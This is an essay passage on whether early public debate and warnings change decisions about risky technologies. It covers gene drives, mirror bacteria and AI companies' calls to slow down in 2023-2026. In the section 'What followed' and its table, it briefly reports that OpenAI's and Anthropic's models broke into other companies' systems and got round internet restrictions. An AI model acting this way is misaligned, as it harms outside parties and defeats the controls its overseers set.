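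In September 2022, a British jury of 21 people who had a genetic condition, or a close connection with someone who did, met for four days near Cambridge. The organisers asked them the much narrower question of whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Most said yes, subject to safeguards.

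British law forbids placing an edited embryo in a womb, and this appears not to have changed. The jury had no official role, and Parliament was not considering a relevant bill. The jurors also had a personal interest in treatments, so their verdict is weak evidence of what the general public would conclude. But their families would use the technology, and their views would be useful to a government that wanted to reconsider the ban.

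### Whether information makes people agree

Defenders of early debate often hope that people will agree more once they know the facts. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and four colleagues tested this in a 2009 study of nanotechnology. They chose the subject because most Americans knew almost nothing about it. Polls had found that the few who knew about it viewed it more favourably, and some researchers had inferred that support would grow as others learned more.

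The team asked about 1,850 Americans whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh its risks. Some read only a brief description of the technology. The others also read two paragraphs of equal length, one about possible benefits and one about possible risks. The team had measured each person's values on two scales. One ran from accepting social hierarchy to wanting equality, and the other from leaving individuals alone to putting the community first.

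Values made little difference among people who had not read the paragraphs. Among those who had, the team estimated that 86% of people with hierarchical and individualist values thought the benefits would be greater, compared with 23% of those with egalitarian and communitarian values. Both groups had read the same balanced text, but people seem to have noticed whichever paragraph fitted what they already believed about business and regulation. The earlier polls were misleading because people who already like technology are more likely to read about it.

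If this is right, a pioneer who informs the public evenly and accurately may divide it. That wouldn't make informing people a mistake, since they may disagree for good reasons once they understand what is at stake. But she can't expect people to agree just because they know the facts.

But reading two paragraphs alone is very different from taking part in a debate. In 2019 James Fishkin and his colleagues at Stanford brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care. The voters received balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups with moderators and questioned experts. Compared with a similar group who stayed at home, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and came to dislike each other less.

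Fishkin's voters discussed familiar political questions, so the result may not carry over to new technologies. But it suggests that people who have to explain their views to each other behave differently from people who read a text and answer a survey. The unanimous verdict in Cambridge fits this, though the city manager had deliberately left out anyone who had already taken a side. People mostly follow a national debate through headlines, which is closer to Kahan's experiment than to a weekend of discussion like Fishkin's.

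### Gene drives

Kevin Esvelt was worried about gene drives and had a chance to speak before anyone had used the technology. An animal normally passes a given version of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Esvelt, then at Harvard, realised in 2013 that CRISPR would make gene drives much easier to build.

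In July 2014 he and three colleagues described the idea in the journal *eLife*, before they had shown that it worked in an animal. They suggested that people might use it against malaria or invasive species, and asked for public discussion before anyone released a gene drive. On the same day, he and a group that included political scientists and lawyers published an article in *Science* on regulatory gaps.

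The warning didn't stop scientists from building a gene drive. Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier at the University of California, San Diego, reported a working CRISPR gene drive in fruit flies in March 2015. That August, their group, the group that had issued the warning, and researchers from several other laboratories jointly recommended ways to keep animals carrying gene drives from escaping. Competitors agreed on precautions within about a year of the warning, which is fast, but they might have done so without it once they saw how well the fruit fly drive spread.

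The clearest effect of debate came from a smaller project. From 2016 Esvelt, who had moved to MIT, asked residents of the islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard whether they wanted his team to engineer mice that resist Lyme disease, which ticks pick up from mice and pass on to people. His team described the process in a 2019 paper, *Mice Against Ticks*. The residents' views, given before he had engineered any mice, led the researchers to decide to use only DNA from the local mouse species if they could. This ruled out a gene drive, the technology Esvelt had helped pioneer.

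The residents influenced this decision fairly easily because the researchers who asked them were also designing the mice, could change the design without discarding a finished product, and had another method available. The residents might have had more trouble persuading a company whose only product was a gene drive.

By 2017 Esvelt thought he had been wrong to suggest, in 2014, using self-spreading gene drives for conservation. Calculations by his group suggested that even a small release of a standard gene drive could spread to most populations of the species worldwide. A drive meant to remove rats from New Zealand might reach countries that wanted to keep them. He told *The New York Times* that he felt he had blown it.

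This illustrates a problem that Collingridge's dilemma creates for pioneers who speak early. Esvelt had to describe the technology before he understood how far it would spread, and conservationists had taken up his suggestion. But he could still correct it, because apparently nobody had released a drive. In response, he also worked on drives that would stop spreading after a few generations. If he had kept quiet until 2017, he would have avoided an embarrassing mistake, but the fruit fly researchers would have made the subject public without him.

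### From a mirror-life project to a warning

Esvelt also helped start the warning about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. It might function normally, but viruses that attack bacteria, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants, might not recognise it.

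In 1992, chemists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and that people should consider this in detail before trying to make them (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Few seem to have done so. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

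*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how this changed. In 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding Esvelt to study biological risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 he explained his worries over dinner to David Relman, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took the question to ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't reassure him either. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of experts tried and failed to show that mirror cells would not threaten humanity.

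Several of them had wanted to build mirror life. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, told Ornes she was embarrassed that she hadn't been the one to raise the risks. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, realised that twenty years of his own work could help make a catastrophe possible. He also remembered that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were at the 2019 meeting where researchers chose the project.

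In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published their warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They thought the bacteria were at least a decade away and should not be created unless new evidence showed they would be safe. Before publication, they had briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British government and several funding bodies. By the time the public heard about the danger, many of the people who might have created the bacteria had changed their minds.

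### The argument over mirror life in 2025 and 2026

Some of the authors set up a charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to keep the discussion going. Meetings took place in Paris, Manchester and Washington in 2025. Participants at that year's Asilomar anniversary endorsed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

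The charity asked the US National Academies to hold one of the Washington meetings, in September. The Academies' proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record a lot of disagreement. One speaker said there was too little evidence to assess the threat, and others wanted a research programme to narrow the differences among experts. Participants couldn't say how a mirror organism would compete with natural ones, whether predators would eat it or how quickly an immune system would respond.

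Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others oppose a broad moratorium on early research, which they say could lead to medicines. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would compete poorly and not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so early. Other critics have pointed out that some sugars on cell surfaces already come in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems can recognise both.

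Some of these questions can be tested without building anything dangerous. Ireland reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed low-risk experiments on whether immune systems would detect mirror molecules. Its computer simulations suggested that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium. But nobody can fully check how such an organism would behave without making one, which is what the warning is meant to prevent.

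The main practical dispute is over where research should stop. Adamala would stop before building mirror ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build them because they could produce drugs more efficiently than chemists can. At the National Academies' workshop, even Ellington, who ranks mirror life about 382nd among the threats to humanity, suggested a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

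In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum to develop rules. On July 28 the American government banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). A footnote in the policy document, ASPR's *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), includes the creation of mirror organisms. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy doesn't ban all privately funded work.

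The ban came out of an executive order on the safety of biological research, and people had been arguing about virus experiments since the bird flu papers. The warning about mirror life therefore can't account for the whole policy. But the policy probably wouldn't have included mirror organisms if nobody had warned about them.

Researchers and officials met again in Singapore in September 2026. In a Straits Times article, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the meeting's co-hosts noted that no binding worldwide ban exists and proposed watching research more closely as it gets nearer to a living mirror organism. They also noted that the ten-year estimate might prove too long, because Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had argued in January that an AI model more powerful than any existing one could considerably shorten the time needed. *A U.S. Strategy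 to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges American policymakers to start now on slow measures such as legislation and treaties.

The warning about mirror bacteria has clearly changed what some scientists do. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating the bacteria had stopped, and several funders have said they won't pay for it. But this research was unusually easy to give up, because nobody could make a mirror bacterium yet, no company sold one, and chemists could keep making mirror molecules for drugs. Scientists have found it much harder to agree about mirror ribosomes, which might be useful.

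The public has had little part in any of this. The meetings mostly brought together scientists, officials and ethicists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the 2024 paper called for public dialogue as well as a moratorium, but so far the moratorium has made more progress.

### What was present when debate changed a decision

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but the ones that changed something have a few features in common.

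| Debate | Decision waiting to be made | Connection to whoever would make it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Whether to allow riskier DNA experiments | The council asked for the board's advice | A delay, stricter rules and a local law |
| GM Nation?, 2003 | Whether to allow commercial GM crops | The government promised to consider the findings | Nothing clearly due to the debate |
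| Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008 | None | None | Nothing known |
| British embryo jury, 2022 | None before Parliament | None | Nothing known |
| Island mice, from 2016 | How to engineer the mice | The designers asked the residents | The team dropped the gene drive |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | What to fund and build next | The authors did the research and briefed funders | Researchers stopped, and funders withdrew |

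In the debates in Cambridge, on the islands and about mirror life, someone was about to make a particular decision, and participants could tell that person what they wanted. GM Nation? also concerned a pending decision, but ministers already had another basis for making it. The forum and the jury had thoughtful participants, but no one was waiting for their conclusions.

Starting debate early was not enough. The 1992 warning about mirror life made much the same point as the successful one about thirty years later. The later warning came from a group that included people who would have built the organisms. The group had checked the danger with immunologists and took its findings directly to funders. The 2008 forum shows that lay participation was not enough either, and mirror-life research changed course with almost none.

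In the successful cases, people also asked researchers to give up little. Harvard could still do its experiments, Esvelt could still try to make resistant mice, and chemists could still develop mirror drugs. None of these debates persuaded anyone to abandon a technology that was already making money. That is a reason to speak before a technology becomes profitable, but a pioneer who wants her warning to matter should also find out who will make the next decision and ask them for something specific.

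## Whether people with a stake in a technology can lead the debate about it

Nobody was selling mirror bacteria when biologists warned about them, so the biologists could recommend stopping the work without losing a product. AI developers have much more at stake because they warn about systems that bring their companies billions of dollars. Most of them keep building while they warn, as de Garis did.

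### From a pause letter to a proposed ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. No leading laboratory paused, and xAI released its first chatbot in November.

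In May another charity, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement included no call to limit AI development, and their companies went on to train much more powerful models.

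Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, signed in May but not in March. Between the two, aged 75, he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company. He told *The New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or its competitors while he worked there. If someone that eminent and that close to retirement felt unable to speak freely as an employee, younger colleagues probably feel even less able to. Hinton also said he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

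In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed the new statement, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

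The company leaders signed the statement that required nothing of them but mostly didn't sign the two that would have required them to stop. Musk signed one of those two, the pause letter, but a six-month pause would have given his new company time to catch up.

### The warnings of 2026

In a 38-page essay at the start of 2026, Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly and sensibly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

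In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing such work. By September, 1,386 people had signed.

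This was a modest request. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and were not calling for a slowdown now. People could therefore sign without believing it was already time to slow down. Employers also had little reason to object. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

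After three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8 and left the industry, writing on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to develop such systems.

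Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei did not propose halting training. He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because people could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then.

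Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

Amodei and Altman repeated their calls on November 30. Amodei now wanted Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block training or releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

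### What followed

It is hard to tell how much the warnings achieved. The companies' behaviour changed in 2026, but that may have been partly because their models had begun breaking into other people's computers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic soon reported similar incidents of its own.

| What happened | What came before it | Likely contribution of the warnings |
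|---|---|---|
| California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025 | California's governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 | Large |
| OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 | Its models attacked Hugging Face and later got round internet restrictions | Small |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators | Amodei's September essay | Very large |
| AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29 | The break-ins, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay | Some, but hard to separate |
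| Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in November | No incident, according to Amodei | Large |

The state laws have the clearest connection to the earlier warnings. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored the Californian bill that failed. Encode, a campaign group that later supported the July letter, co-sponsored both that bill and the one that passed. Hinton and Bengio had argued publicly for the failed bill.

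Congress has mostly listened to AI executives without acting. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and Amodei testified that July. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that the September campaign had produced no new laws and no real enforcement by early December 2026. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Democrats then won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* suggests that these victories and public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

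President Trump refused to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes his explanation that "whoever wins AI wins". The article also reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. Trump had already ordered his officials in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

The companies' own delays are real but small. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller research projects continued during the six-week delay and so will make up some of the lost time. Still, he pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than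 a few months apart, and a company that cared only about winning would not have given up six weeks.

In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says he thinks the incidents and the warnings together pushed the subject into the centre of public debate, but that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The history so far fits both opinions. De Garis gave similar warnings for two decades without any break-ins to point to, and few people took much notice.

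### Are the warnings advertising?

The simplest suspicion is that companies that warn their product might kill people are advertising how powerful it is. Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, said in September that AI companies stressed security because they planned to sell security products. He asked who wouldn't want a market that was "hysterical about their product", according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express.

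There is some precedent for people with a stake in a technology leading the debate about it. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse. Newspapers around the world covered the decision, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

But some of the people giving warnings were worried before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls working on AI risks in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, and asking himself whether he should be in the field. Coxon insisted that the fears were not a marketing stunt. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes his claim that executives choose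 sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. Outsiders can't check that claim, but Coxon had stopped working for the companies and had less reason to promote them.

Huang's suspicion could be right even if nobody is lying, because a sincere warning can still be good for business. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest stock market listing in history, so years of talk about catastrophe hadn't frightened investors away. Its shares also rose more than 10% on the day of Amodei's November essay, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise isn't good evidence that the essay pleased investors.

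A better way to tell candour from advertising is to look at what a company admits. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises language-technology researchers who talk to reporters to keep expectations realistic, since overpromising may have helped cause earlier collapses in AI funding. When a project goes wrong, he thinks they should also explain what people should have done differently, or why nobody should have attempted it. The reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real companies' systems did some of this. They are more convincing than a general statement about extinction because they described specific failures that customers, regulators and courts could hold against OpenAI and Anthropic.

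### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Days after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who study the harms of language models, complained that its signatories were worrying about hypothetical dangers and ignoring what AI companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. On this view, a company that talks about future extinction can avoid discussing its wages or its training data.

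Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested how news headlines about AI affect people's worries in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

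This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once, but it doesn't show that governments or newspapers can deal with both. A Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a minister who spends a week on superintelligence has a week less for facial recognition. The critics could therefore be right about politicians, even though they seem to be wrong about the public. Participants in the experiment also read only a few headlines, whereas the public has now had several years of them.

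The September proposals also show that the subjects of present harm and future catastrophe overlap. The break-ins did modest harm, and Amodei used them as evidence of a future catastrophe. Embedded evaluators could look for both present harms and signs of catastrophe, but only if someone asks them to report on more than the danger of losing control.

### Would the proposed rules favour the companies that propose them?

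The critics who make this charge have little else in common. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. He argues that big laboratories can afford audits and risk assessments, while small firms with many customised models can't. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, described the large companies' plan to coordinate as a cartel.

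Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes the most careful version of the argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks Amodei asks only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as rules requiring competitors to adopt tests Anthropic already uses. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

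Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, Anthropic investors will probably be paying them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

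Amodei answered part of this in his November essay. He wrote that only a law could make every company comply, and he wanted government agencies or licensed independent bodies to run the tests and a regulator to have the power to ban the release of dangerous models. A law doesn't solve the problem of pay, but banking regulators have the same problem and still do something useful.

The companies' record on bills is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while Musk supported the bill. Altman told senators in 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but said in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". That change is hard to reconcile with either a consistent plan to shut out competitors through regulation or a consistent fear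 of extinction. Brockman, who now wants limits on superintelligence, helped fund a political group that opposed state AI rules and campaigned against the main sponsor of New York's law.

Regulation can avoid overburdening small firms. California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same companies accused of shaping the law to benefit themselves. Exempting smaller developers from those duties carries a risk, because somebody can download a small model and remove its safeguards. But legislators can debate where to set the threshold without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

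The interests of people who warn about a technology are easier to see in the other policies they support. In November Amodei supported three bills to tighten controls on exports of advanced American technology such as AI chips. He has security reasons for this, and the bills would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

His critics have interests too. Huang sells AI chips, Gomez competes with Anthropic, and Sacks invests in technology companies. Clément Delangue, who objected that a handful of laboratories couldn't solve AI safety in private, runs Hugging Face, which depends on developers sharing their models openly. Disqualifying everyone with a stake would leave few people who understand the systems.

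### Do the warnings speed up the race?

A more serious charge is that warning about a technology can speed it up, because this doesn't depend on bad motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning about superhuman AI since the early 2000s. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

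Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the companies' history partly supports him. OpenAI's founders were afraid of leaving the technology to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Each group heard or gave a warning and responded by starting another competitor. According to Coxon, Anthropic still feels compelled to race because it thinks someone less careful will otherwise get there first.

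Amodei replies that Anthropic creates a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible. In his November essay he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. Other companies then become more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this a "cool dynamic" but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which makes others race too. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

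These effects are hard to weigh against each other. ChatGPT's commercial success would have started a race even if nobody had mentioned extinction. But the warnings that seem to have sped up AI development the most reached people who had the money or skill to build AI and who concluded that they should build it first. A warning to the general public is less likely to have this effect, since most people can't build a rival model.

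### How much a warning from an interested person is worth

Even without knowing what Amodei privately thinks, a listener can decide how seriously to take him by asking how likely he would be to give the same warning if there were no danger.

Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. The head of the company would warn her with 90% probability if it were, and with 60% probability if it weren't, because warnings bring attention. She also knows one researcher at the company. He would resign and warn her with 20% probability if the system were dangerous, and with 2% probability if it weren't, because resigning costs him his salary. If a is the chance of a warning when the system is dangerous and b the chance when it is safe, her estimate after hearing the warning should be

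0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

| Who warns her | Chance if dangerous (a) | Chance if safe (b) | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head of the company | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| The researcher who resigns | 20% | 2% | 53% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a warning is much better evidence when the person giving it sacrifices something to do so. By this standard, Coxon's resignation should count for more than Amodei's essays, especially since NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in the company vested.

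The calculation only works for a researcher she had picked in advance. If a company has 5,000 employees and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning over a false alarm, the chance that at least one will is over 99%. Newspapers will report a resignation but not the employees who stayed. A single resignation by someone nobody had heard of beforehand is therefore much weaker evidence than the table suggests.

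The number of people who agree is more informative. More than a thousand signatures on the July letter would be hard to attribute to a few unusually anxious employees. But signing was easy, since the signers' employers endorsed the request and people who doubted that a slowdown was needed could still sign. Ya Libnan also carries Axios's report that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models their companies have built, and that some want to stop training new ones. A published survey that counted how many employees hold these views would be better evidence than any of the letters.

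### Do scientists lose credibility when they take sides?

Research on this question has mostly been about climate scientists. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he only reported a finding or described the risks. In others he urged action on climate change in general, limits on carbon dioxide from coal power stations, or more nuclear power stations. Advocacy didn't by itself make him less credible. People found him about equally credible in every version except the one about nuclear power, where his credibility fell because he recommended a solution that some of them disliked.

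Later studies mostly agree. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, review experiments in which advocacy didn't reduce scientists' credibility or trustworthiness, though it may have made them seem slightly less objective. They also cite evidence that scientists can gain trust by presenting policies as options rather than instructions. Endorsing a politician is riskier. In an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 election. Trump supporters who were told this trusted *Nature* much less, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

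Scientists also start with a good deal of trust. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found average trust in scientists of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 83% thought scientists should communicate with the public, and about half wanted them to be more involved in making policy. But only 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's views, which matters for anyone who hopes to start a debate.

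Scientists themselves are more nervous than these results seem to justify. In 2018, Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 people, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Most were climate researchers, and six worked mainly in communication. Some feared that advocacy would bias their science, or look as if it had, and that speaking outside their expertise would abuse their position. Others thought they had a duty to sound the alarm, and that correcting misuses of evidence defended science. The scientists worried most about losing the trust of their colleagues, who judge their research. The interviews help us understand why scientists hold back but can't show how many do, because Messling and colleagues found participants partly through personal recommendations.

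### From climate scientists to company leaders

These findings apply best to people like Hinton, who no longer works for a company, and Bengio, who is an academic. An AI company's chief executive differs from the scientist in Kotcher's posts in at least two important ways.

He has money at stake. The Wellcome Global Monitor, which surveyed more than 140,000 people around the world in 2018, found that they trusted company scientists less than university scientists to work for the public's benefit. Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general, so their figures probably overstate how much people trust Altman and Amodei.

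He also keeps doing what he warns about, as climate scientists do if they fly to conferences about emissions. In two online studies, Shahzeen Attari and colleagues (2016) described climate researchers with large or small carbon footprints. People found the researchers with large footprints much less credible and were less inclined to follow their advice on saving energy. An AI developer who warns about superintelligence while training the next model probably loses credibility in the same way, as de Garis did with the critics who called him a hypocrite.

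On the other hand, people find a speaker more persuasive when he argues against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal persuaded people when he argued for stronger courts but not when he argued for weaker ones. A chief executive who asks the government to restrict his company should therefore be more persuasive, but only if the audience believes the restrictions will hurt him, and Sacks and Gomez tell people the opposite. To convince people otherwise, Anthropic would have to support a rule that plainly hurts it more than its competitors, and the evaluators that Altman immediately agreed to adopt are not an obvious example.

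No experiment seems to have tested AI executives directly in this way. Researchers could easily run one by showing people the same warning from an executive, an employee, someone who has resigned and a university scientist, and varying whether the speaker asks for regulation that would cost them money.

### Who chooses the options

People with a stake in a technology can give useful warnings about it even if they aren't the right people to choose what the public discusses. AI researchers, for example, see AI differently from the public. When Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 of them for a 2025 report, more than half thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with a much smaller share of the British public.

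Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found a similar gap when they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions in May 2024. The questions were only about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as pain. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate these systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. The results may not apply to AI in general, but they suggest that if researchers choose the questions for a debate, they could leave out the option of never building the technology, which many other people would choose.

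Amodei's three-step plan assigns tasks to evaluators, companies and governments but none to the public, although he gave more time for public deliberation as one reason to slow down. In September he wrote that Anthropic had sought a middle way between building AI too fast and not building it, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, which is narrower than a say in whether companies build it.

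The October 2025 statement comes closest to letting the public decide, since its signatories want no superintelligence without strong public support. They didn't say how to measure that support. A referendum, an opinion poll and a citizens' panel could easily give different answers, and AI companies would have an interest in which method governments chose.
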